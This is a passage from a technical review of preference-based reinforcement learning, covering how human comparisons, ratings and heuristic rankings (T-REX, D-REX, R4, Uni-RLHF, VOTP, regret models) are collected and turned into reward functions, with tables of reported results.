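Some pairs are more informative than others, so Christiano's team drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had three reward networks predict the answer to each, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Yuan and colleagues got better results with the same method and 100 crowd labels per task, raising the score from 47 to 64 in a maze task and from 43 to 63 in a Hopper task. The method requires judges to be available more than once, because the networks need some labels before differences in their predictions are useful. Yuan's team collected labels for 20 random pairs and then for two rounds of 40.

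If the agent trains while people are labelling, the labels also have to be spread over time. For the robots, Christiano's team spent a quarter of the comparisons on the behaviour of an untrained policy. After T steps of training, they asked for labels at a rate proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so the rate had halved after two million steps. Early labels give the agent a usable reward from the start, and later ones correct the reward as the agent reaches new situations. For Atari, the team trained the reward network on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behaviour had enough weight.

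Real contractors do not label on a set schedule, and Christiano's team suspected that the uneven pace had hurt their results by concentrating labels on a narrow range of behaviour. Uni-RLHF lets people label at their own pace while the agent keeps training. In a demonstration, a simulated walker learned to do repeated front flips from 200 answers, with the reward network retrained after every 50.

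### Time and money

Christiano's contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per query on average, so a task needed 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. The team estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours and would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

The estimate covers only the time spent answering, not the time needed to write the instructions, train the judges and check their work. Longer recordings and repeated labels add more work. Collecting six labels for each of the 66 pairs in a T-REX ranking takes at least 396 judgments per game, each of which requires comparing two full playthroughs.

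### Ratings that become rankings

A person can also rate a single recording, for example as bad, neutral or good, instead of comparing two. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, a method that turns such ratings into a ranking. R4 assumes that every trajectory with a higher rating is better than every trajectory with a lower one, and makes no assumption about the order of trajectories with the same rating.

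At each training step, R4 draws one trajectory from each class and ranks them by their predicted returns. The loss is the average squared difference between these predicted ranks and the ratings. For example, if three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the network ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is ((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 3, or about 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps and provide no useful gradient, so R4 uses a smooth approximation.

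A rating can order many pairs at once. If someone sorts 100 trajectories into four classes of 25, the classes imply an order for 3,750 pairs, whereas 100 comparisons order only 100 directly. The 3,750 pairs are not independent evidence, since one wrong rating can misorder a trajectory relative to dozens of others. Ratings can also show that two trajectories are both bad, which a comparison cannot.

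Kharyal and colleagues used simulated feedback on six robot tasks to compare R4 with three methods that learn from comparisons and an earlier method that learns from ratings. R4 reached higher final returns than all the other methods in four of the tasks. Each method received the same number of labels, so a person would have to watch twice as many clips for the comparison methods. R4 also used its own schedule and its own way of choosing clips, so the results do not isolate the effect of asking for ratings.

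Eight people then gave 100 ratings per task for one or both of two robot tasks. They chose how many classes to use and ended up with between 4 and 12, some containing only a single trajectory. They often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns. Even so, R4 performed only slightly worse with their ratings than with simulated ones. A 3 on a 4-class scale does not mean the same as a 3 on a 12-class scale, and the researchers trained separate reward models for each participant.

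Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were not also asked to make comparisons, so the study can't be used to tell whether rating or comparing is easier. Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found ratings less effortful, but Christiano's team found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The two findings may be compatible, because sorting recordings into a few classes is less demanding than giving each one an exact score.

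People can also score an agent live, while it is acting. Their standards tend to drift over a session, so the same score can mean different things early and late. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts live scores into comparisons between moments close together in time and filters out ambiguous cases. A second version combines reward models from many users into a consensus. In three environments, the method did better than learning from the scores directly.

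### People compared with an oracle

Christiano and colleagues ran the same tasks with human judges and with an oracle. On the simulated robots, 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 to 700 oracle labels, depending on the task. But on Ant, human labels worked better than the oracle's, apparently because the instructions told the judges to prioritize standing upright. The task's own reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful to the agent.

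On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as or slightly worse than 5,500 oracle labels, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels. The team suggests human labels sometimes did worse because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run disagreed with each other, and labels arrived unevenly. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

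In Enduro, where the player has to overtake other cars, an agent trained on human comparisons beat a similar one trained on the true score. An agent that explores at random seldom passes a car, so it learns little from the score. The human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

Each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle results average five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. One of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks, Reacher and HalfCheetah, and one contractor did not follow the labelling schedule in Hopper. The experiments show that human labels can work about as well as an oracle, but the exact ratios are unreliable.

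### Crowd workers ranking whole games

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with human rankings of the same 12 demonstrations per game that they had ranked by true return. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched two full games side by side and chose A, B or "Not Sure". The team collected six labels per pair and used the majority answer, dropping pairs with no majority or a majority for "Not Sure". The scores are again the best of three training runs.

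| Game | Best demonstration | Ranking accuracy | Pairs kept | T-REX, crowd ranking | T-REX, true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 63.0% | 54 | 3,457 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 88.1% | 59 | 253 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 58.6% | 58 | 0.03 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 77.6% | 58 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | 79.6% | 54 | −13 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 75.9% | 58 | 66,082 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 80.4% | 56 | 655 | 747 |
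| Space Invaders | 600 | 84.7% | 59 | 1,005 | 1,033 |

The paper's main text gives an accuracy range of 63% to 88%, but its table lists 58.6% for Enduro. This omission matters because the crowd ranking did the most harm on Enduro.

With crowd rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, it scored higher than with the true ranking. Two best-of-three results can easily differ by chance, so these higher scores don't show that wrong labels help.

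Accuracy alone seems unlikely to explain the different outcomes in Beam Rider and Enduro. The majority was right on 34 pairs in both games, and wrong on 20 in Beam Rider and 24 in Enduro. It may matter which pairs were wrong, since swapping the two best playthroughs does less damage than swapping the best and the worst. Enduro was also already difficult for T-REX, which had failed there on short segments even with correct rankings.

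The small number of dropped pairs in Enduro suggests that the workers shared some of their mistakes. If six workers make independent mistakes and their majority is right only 59% of the time, about 20 of 66 pairs should end in a 3–3 tie, but only eight were dropped. "Not Sure" votes might have prevented some ties, so this is only weak evidence of systematic error.

Brown and colleagues regard these accuracies as a worst case, because the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random. Brown's team did not use worked examples or pairs with known answers, the measures that later brought Yuan's workers to 98% agreement on the driving task.

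### Can people do better than the score?

In *Uni-RLHF*, policies trained with crowd labels matched or beat those trained with a scripted teacher's labels in all five Atari games tested. *Uni-RLHF* collected 2,000 comparisons per game, fitted a reward to them, and used it to train a policy offline on stored games. The table gives the mean game score and standard deviation over three runs.

| Game | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
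|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Crowd labels have a large, clear advantage over scripted labels only in Breakout, though they also look better in Q\*bert. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the differences between crowd and scripted labels are much smaller than the variation between runs.

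The Breakout result is weak evidence for Yuan and colleagues' suggestion that people notice details of the game that a simple reward function misses. Success in the table is measured by game score, and the agent trained directly on the score did best, averaging 79.9. The workers were also instructed to prefer the Breakout clip that scored more, so they were trying to apply the same criterion as the scripted teacher.

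More likely, two seconds of Breakout often contain too little scoring to separate the clips. If neither clip shows a broken brick, they tie on score, but a person can see that one player returned the ball and the other missed it. Christiano's oracle compared clips of similar length, and agents trained on its labels scored 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. But the oracle also applied a penalty when an episode ended, so its labels contained some information about losing.

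Pong is a problem for this explanation, because scripted labels did as well as crowd labels there even though two seconds of Pong often contain no point either. Counting the ties among the scripted labels in each game would test the explanation directly.

The driving tasks are better evidence that people can improve on a written reward. The researchers had designed a reward with eight parts, including distance travelled and penalties for collisions and lane changes. They measured performance separately, by the share of trips completed successfully. Averaged over three tasks, policies trained on crowd labels succeeded on 71% of trips, compared with 70% for the designed reward and 63% for scripted labels based on it. The advantage came from left turns, where crowd labels reached 70% and the designed reward 53%. In one example, the policy trained on crowd labels waited behind a stopped car,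 while the other policy hit it.

On simulated running and walking robots, the better source depended on the rest of the system. The next table gives scores averaged over nine datasets, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are algorithms that learn a policy from stored data. The simple reward network scores each step separately, while the transformer also uses earlier steps.

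| Algorithm | Reward network | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | Simple | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | Transformer | 78.3 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | Simple | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 76.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL, scripted and crowd labels perform almost equally. TD3BC does 23 points better with scripted labels when using the simple network, but 8 points better with crowd labels when using the transformer. Testing only one of these combinations could therefore make either source look better.

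### When there are only ten labels

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, VOTP, which needs far fewer answers from people. It starts with ten labelled pairs per task. A video model pretrained on recordings of everyday human activities turns each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips have similar lists. VOTP then matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones using optimal transport, which pairs up two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. If one new clip resembles the better clips in labelled pairs and another resembles the worse ones, VOTP ranks the first above the second. It labels thousands of pairs this way and discards the least certain labels.

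Luu and colleagues compared starting from human labels with starting from scripted labels on seven datasets. Scores for the walking and hopping tasks are on the same scale as above, and the others are success rates for a robot arm.

| Dataset | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 ± 6.0 | 109.3 ± 1.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.3 ± 5.6 | 59.4 ± 8.8 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.1 ± 2.2 | 90.8 ± 7.0 |
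| Open a door | 84.0 ± 8.4 | 85.6 ± 8.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 ± 11.7 | 70.4 ± 6.5 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 55.9 ± 11.3 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 56.8 ± 11.3 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The scripted results for the last two tasks are identical, which looks like a copying error. The paper's main results give the same average for sweeping, 57.6, but a standard deviation of 7.4, so the error seems to affect only the standard deviation and not the overall average of 78.6.

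The two Walker datasets account for the whole gap between human and scripted labels. Without them, the averages are 75.6 for human labels and 75.2 for scripted ones. The comparison also omits a Hopper dataset on which even large numbers of scripted labels had failed. Luu and colleagues used human labels for that dataset in their main experiments, so including it would probably have favoured human labels.

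Tests of human labels on stored data should include a policy trained with zero reward as a baseline, because an agent that learns from stored data can do well by imitating good behaviour in the data. Luu and colleagues also trained policies with a reward of zero everywhere. On the same seven datasets, those policies averaged 54.2, compared with 81.6 for policies trained on the true reward. On the Walker medium-expert dataset, training with zero reward gave a score of 100.7, higher than the 90.8 from human labels.

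## What people judge when they compare behaviour

An attentive person can rank clips in a different order from their true returns because they value something the score leaves out. Ibarz and colleagues saw this when they replaced their oracle with contractors in Atari games. The contractors had no experience of reinforcement learning and were given the same instructions as Christiano's. In most games, agents trained on the contractors' labels scored about as well as those trained on the oracle's. Agents trained on human labels scored better in Beam Rider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

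Careless mistakes explain only part of this. The contractors mislabelled 5–10% of pairs, but similar error rates in an oracle's labels did little harm in most games. The main exception was Montezuma's Revenge.

### Labels that reward progress

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. This is sensible for a 1.7-second clip, where a hit is often the only good thing visible. But the learned reward then favoured hits, and the agent sometimes did best by dropping the ball, because the restart gave it an easy one to hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors tended to mark down deaths, which made the agent passive.

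The contractors also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This resembles reward shaping, in which engineers deliberately add reward for intermediate steps to guide the agent towards a distant goal. In games that are hard to explore, where this might be expected to help most, the labels instead created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour.

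Suppose a judge approves of steps towards a door and is indifferent to steps away from it, and the network learns to give 1 for the first and 0 for the second. An agent can then pace back and forth indefinitely, earning 1 per round trip without ever opening the door. The judge meant that the agent should carry on, but the network rewards the step for its own sake. Shaping does not always do harm, and the team thinks it probably explains the better result in Beam Rider.

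### Two models of a preference

Researchers who use the Bradley-Terry formula normally assume that people compare the reward collected inside each clip, known as the partial return.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. They call this shortfall regret. If chance plays no part in the task,

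regret = V\*(start) − (return of the clip + V\*(end))

where V\*(s) is the highest return that an agent could still collect from state s. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses the difference in regret instead of the difference in return, with A and B swapped because lower regret is better:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret of B − regret of A)))

In one example task, the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Each clip below lasts two steps and starts with the agent five steps from the goal.

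| Clip | Distance at end | Return | V\*(start) | V\*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks towards the goal | 3 | −2 | −5 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Walks away from it | 7 | −2 | −5 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The returns are equal, so the partial-return model gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen. The regret model gives the first clip a 98% chance, which is surely closer to what most people would do.

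The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In another example from the paper, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because the car has not hit the wall yet, but the second has the lower regret.

If chance plays a part, the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where Q\*(s, a) is the average return from taking action a and playing perfectly afterwards. This removes luck from the judgment. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high return but positive regret if buying tickets loses money on average.

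The difference between the models matters most for short clips. If two recordings start in the same state and run to the end of a deterministic task, the regret and partial-return models give the same probabilities. The crowd workers who compared whole games for T-REX therefore had less reason to depart from the score in this way than contractors who saw a second or two.

### Which model fits people better

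Knox and colleagues tested the models on Amazon Mechanical Turk with a delivery game. A van moves around a 10 × 10 grid and loses 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road surface. It also gains a point for a coin and loses one for a roadblock. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns 50 points, or hits a sheep, which loses 50. The team explained the rewards to the workers as sums of money, let them drive the van, and then asked each of them to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, the team had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

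The regret model predicted the answers better. Its average loss on held-out comparisons was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the workers' actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so even the regret model leaves most of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more (a correlation of about 0.3).

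The workers had learned the true reward before they started, so these results can't be due to ignorance of the scoring. However, the task was a small grid with no randomness, which is far simpler than most tasks people would want humans to judge.

The team then learned rewards from the same answers under each model. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, and with about 180 or more, both models always did. However, the team had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve the partial-return model's results, and without that batch its policies did worse than moving at random.

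In theory, regret-based answers also carry more information. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of this kind, any reward that fits them best has the same optimal policies as the true reward, even if the judges never err. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, a judge who goes by regret prefers whichever action is better on average, and a ranking of the outcomes doesn't show which one that is. The drawback is computational, because fitting a reward under the regret model requires estimating the best possible play under each candidate reward. The experiments used an approximation designed for rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

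### Reading regret as reward

Most systems still fit the partial-return model. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that if people judge by regret, such a system learns the optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. In the walking example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, although the true reward is −1 for both.

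This mistake can be harmless, or even useful. An agent that maximises the exact advantage as if it were a reward has the same optimal policies as under the true reward. It can also learn faster, because each step's reward already shows whether the action was good. The team suggests that this may be why the partial-return model has worked so well in practice despite poorly describing how people judge behaviour.

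The trouble comes from errors in the learned function. Labels on clips of equal length still can't rule out an added constant at every step, and here the constant can do harm. If the network adds 1.5 in the walking example, a step towards the goal gains 1.5 and a step away loses 0.5. The agent can then gain 1 per round trip by pacing back and forth, so it never finishes. This looks much like the pits in the Atari games, although Ibarz and colleagues did not test whether their contractors were judging by regret. A constant that is too low makes the agent end the task as soon as it can, which is bad if the task is to keep going.

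Knox and colleagues tested this account in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, using simulated evaluators who judged behaviour by regret. They compared agents that maximised the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest learned value in each state. The two did equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the team could predict which did better from whether an agent could gain reward under the learned function by going round in a loop.

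An engineer can reduce the problem by letting clips continue past the end of the task, with extra steps that always earn zero. This ties the learned values to a fixed point. In the experiments, it moved the value of the best action closer to 0, but not all the way. Giving every attempt the same length also helps, because the agent then can't gain by finishing early or late.

### Asking people to judge differently

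An engineer can try to get judges to follow a preference model instead of changing the model to suit them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). Some participants saw each clip's return or regret on screen as they compared clips. Others first learned to work out one of these quantities and practised judging by it, then compared clips without the display. Another group learned to judge this way in the delivery game, then judged clips from a space game with different rewards.

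The table shows how often people's answers matched each rule, compared with a control group that had no such help.

| Experiment | Partial return: control | Partial return: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures shown on screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained in the same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Trained in one game, tested in another | 60.0% | 86% | 72.9% | About the same |

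In all three experiments, the control group's judgments were closer to regret than to partial return. Training could still bring people to follow either rule in the game they had practised on. Afterwards, trained participants rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. Each group had only ten people, but the experiment with two games gave similar averages of 4.8 for partial return and 6.6 for regret.

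Regret is harder to calculate, however. Participants who learned regret and then moved to the space game found it harder to concentrate than those who had learned partial return, and rated themselves worse at calculating the quantity they had learned. The team thinks this fatigue is why the training did not carry over, though the control group's answers were already close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

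A simpler method is to change the question. Compared with the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to make people consider the expected outcome moved them towards regret instead. The wording of a question therefore needs testing before use. The samples were also small and selective. The first of the two wording experiments kept 27 of its 60 participants after comprehension checks.

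Labels that follow the assumed model more closely do not always produce a better reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge by regret and fitted a regret model to their answers, the resulting policies were near-optimal more often than those learned from the control group's answers. In the same game, training people to judge by partial return and fitting a partial-return model made the results worse. The researchers attribute this to the limited information in partial-return comparisons, which remains a problem however closely people follow the rule.

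### What the judge thinks the agent can do

Regret compares a clip with perfect play, but a judge may not expect the agent to play perfectly. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better only for a skilled driver. Their model replaces perfect play in the regret formula with the play the judge expects from the agent after training. Two people who want the same thing can then give opposite labels because one expects the car to drive better.

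To test this on people, the team made pairs of driving-simulator clips in which both cars drove legally, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Before comparing 15 pairs, some participants watched a video of the car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither. Of 259 participants, the team analysed 46 in each group, using only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had seen no video.

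The crash video may have reminded people of the dangers of driving in general and also lowered their opinion of this car. The team partly addressed this by asking participants which skills the car still needed to learn. Those who had seen the crash described the car's abilities less favourably.

In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues measured how much judges' wrong beliefs lowered an agent's return. The agent had to cross a grid with cliffs, and some of its actions were random no matter how well it had trained. Simulated judges chose between clips based on the share of random actions they expected. The table shows the trained agent's average return.

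| Judge expects | Agent 0% random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns, but the agent with 10% random actions did better when the judge expected none. Overconfidence did fairly little harm, since agents lost at most about 1.1 points compared with a correct belief when judges expected them to be flawless. A flawless agent lost between 4.4 and 6.2 points when judges underrated it. These results come from one small grid, so the sizes of the differences may not carry over to other tasks.

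The team recommends telling judges about the agent's known limits, or showing them recordings of its current behaviour before they label. The recordings need to be representative, because a selection that hides the agent's failures would bias the labels towards what the person choosing the recordings wanted.

### Judges who want different things

People may also disagree because their aims differ. Suppose 60% of judges want a walking robot to be fast and 40% want it to be steady, and all of them feel strongly. Together, they choose a fast clip over a steady one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a gap of only ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A single person who barely minds either way could have produced the same labels. An agent trained on these labels will still go for speed, and the 40% get nothing they wanted. Taking a majority vote on each pair removes the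 minority's answers from the data.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning a few reward functions instead of one. Its method, PREC, starts with clips that each user has marked as good or bad. It assigns each user to the reward network that best explains that user's marks, refits each network mainly to the marks of its own users, and repeats. PREC then trains one policy with each network. A separate reward for every user would in principle fit individual tastes more closely, but each one would have to be learned from very few labels. A manufacturer would also have many more policies to check for safety, which matters for products such as powered exoskeletons.

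The team tested PREC with 30 simulated users on four walking and running robots, with 50 or 100 labels per user. The users differed in how much they cared about three qualities, such as stability and keeping to a target speed. With three or five reward functions, PREC gave users higher average satisfaction than either a single pooled reward or a separate reward for each user. It also did better for the least satisfied 30% of users. The advantage largely remained when the team corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

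All the users were simulated. Their tastes never changed and were always a weighted mix of the same three qualities, so they were probably easier to group than real people would be. The engineer also has to choose the number of groups, and anyone with unusual aims can still end up in a group that does not suit them.

### When disagreement with the score is not an error

Ranking accuracy counts every disagreement with the true return as a mistake. That is reasonable when the only aim of an experiment is a high score, but a written score often omits things its author wanted. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the oracle's labels on the Ant robot, and better than agents trained on the true score in Enduro. In the driving study, either a cautious clip or a fast one can be the right choice, depending on who will be in the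 car.

The penalty for dying in Montezuma's Revenge is harder to classify. Many people would want an agent that stays alive, so the contractors may have been adding a reasonable aim that the game leaves out. But they presumably did not want an agent that hardly does anything, so the reward learned from their judgments was flawed even if the aim was sound.

An engineer who finds that judges disagree with the score therefore needs to know why before trying to fix the disagreement. If the judges are judging by regret, the engineer can fit a different model or handle the end of the task more carefully. If they want something the score omits, correcting their labels would remove the information that made their judgments useful. The engineer can find out directly by showing the judges the trained agent and asking whether it does what they had in mind.

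## Ordering whole trajectories by how they were produced

A heuristic ordering ranks trajectories by facts that are easy to record, such as when a learner produced a trajectory or how many of its actions were random. The engineer has to assume that these facts correlate with quality, and where that assumption is wrong, the ranking errors are systematic.

Researchers have tried three such rules on whole trajectories: a learner's later attempts rank above its earlier ones, runs with less noise rank above runs with more, and a demonstrator's behaviour ranks above the agent's.

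### Later attempts above earlier ones

Someone watching a beginner practise can often guess the goal from what changes. To test this idea, Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent on three simulated robots for 500 training steps, saved its policy every 5 steps, and recorded one trajectory from each saved policy. They ran T-REX twice on the same recordings, once with the true ranking and once with the order in which the agent produced them. The table shows distance travelled, with standard deviations over 25 trials (five training runs, five attempts each). Later stages include better demonstrations.

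| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | True ranking | Training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 ± 1.9 | 51.4 ± 4.5 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 ± 11.0 | 54.9 ± 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 ± 3.8 | 154.7 ± 57.4 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 ± 3.2 | 10.7 ± 3.8 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 ± 1.7 | 11.4 ± 0.6 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 11.2 ± 0.6 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 ± 2.9 | 5.6 ± 5.9 |
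| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 ± 2.5 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |

Training order did better in four rows and worse in the other four. With either ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration everywhere except in Ant stage 2. Training order was most clearly worse in Hopper stage 3 and Ant stage 2, where the gaps are much larger than the spread between trials. In HalfCheetah stage 3, training order has the higher average, but the spread of 57 means some trials fell far below it.

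In the paper's table, policies learned from training order beat the other imitation methods everywhere except in Ant stage 2 and Hopper stage 3. The main text mentions only the Ant exception. In Hopper stage 3, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, reached 12.6, compared with 11.2 for the policy learned from training order.

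The experiment also doesn't show that training order can be used to rank trajectories without a known reward. The PPO agent improved by training on the true reward, and the researchers used the true returns again to pick the recordings for each stage. An engineer with such a learner already has the reward, so the rule would be more useful for a learner whose reward nobody has written down, such as a person practising a skill. The experiment didn't include one.

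A learner's performance varies from one attempt to the next, so a training order can swap neighbours of similar quality, which is fairly harmless. It is worse if the learner forgets a skill or settles into a bad habit, because all its later attempts then rank too high. The network can also learn to reward anything that changed steadily during training. The HalfCheetah agent crawled at first and only later tried to walk upright, so its training order could teach the network to reward an upright posture as well as speed.

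A similar rule has recently been used to train language models. In self-rewarding training, a model writes answers, judges them itself and learns from its own preferences. According to *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the preferred and rejected answers improve together, so the contrast between them shrinks and the model has less to learn from. The paper proposes taking the rejected answers from the initial model and using a next-generation model to help select the preferred ones, so the model's age decides only which answers count as worse. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of answer quality, from 19.69% to 29.44% with the same computing resources.

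### Less noise above more noise

D-REX, by Brown and colleagues, makes its own ranking from unranked demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator does better than random behaviour and that a copy of the demonstrator gets worse as more of its actions become random.

1. Copy the demonstrator. A network learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, a method known as behavioural cloning. The team used one recording of 1,000 steps for each simulated robot and ten recordings for each Atari game. Unlike T-REX, this step needs a record of the actions.
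2. Add noise. At every step, the program replaces the copy's action with a random one with probability ε.
3. Run the noisy policies. For Atari, the team made 20 runs at each of five noise levels: 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
4. Rank the runs by noise level. A run with a lower ε counts as better. Two runs at the same level give no label.
5. Fit a reward to this ranking with T-REX and train a policy on it.

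The five noise levels form 10 pairs of levels, and each pair of levels gives 20 × 20 = 400 pairs of runs. The ranking therefore has 4,000 labelled pairs, compared with 66 for T-REX, but all 4,000 labels come from one assumed order of the five levels. The team cut the runs into segments to get 40,000 training pairs.

For the robots, they made five runs at each of 20 noise levels from 0 to 0.95. This gives 190 pairs of noise levels with 25 pairs of runs each, or 4,750 pairs of runs in total. They then dropped pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which left 105 × 25 = 2,625. This removed the labels most likely to be wrong, and they found that it made reward training more stable.

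The paper also gives an argument for why noise should hurt. Suppose that the copy picks the best of n actions with probability β in every state. The noisy policy then picks a worse action with probability

p = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(n − 1)/n

With ten actions and β = 0.8, p is 0.2 without noise, 0.55 at ε = 0.5 and 0.9 at ε = 1. This means about 200, 550 and 900 mistakes on average in a run of 1,000 steps, which is long enough for the actual counts to stay close to these averages.

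The formula also shows that the rankings can fail if the demonstrator is close to random. If β equals 1/n, p is the same at every noise level, so the labels carry no information. If β is lower than 1/n, noisier runs are better on average, but D-REX ranks them lower. For example, with four actions and a copy that picks the best one only 20% of the time, p falls from 0.8 without noise to 0.75 with pure noise. A demonstrator can do worse than random if, for instance, it has learned a habit that reliably leads to failure.

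### What D-REX achieved

Partly trained PPO agents supplied the demonstrations for two robots and seven Atari games. The table gives the average result over 20 attempts for the best of three training runs. For the Atari games, the last column gives the results of an agent whose only reward was 1 at every step.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloned policy | GAIL | Survival bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
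| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

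D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. In HalfCheetah it scored 973, against 188 for the best demonstration, although the cloned policy scored only −116. The cloned policy therefore doesn't have to perform well, as long as noise makes it worse. In six of the seven games, the worst of the D-REX agent's 20 attempts beat the demonstrator's worst.

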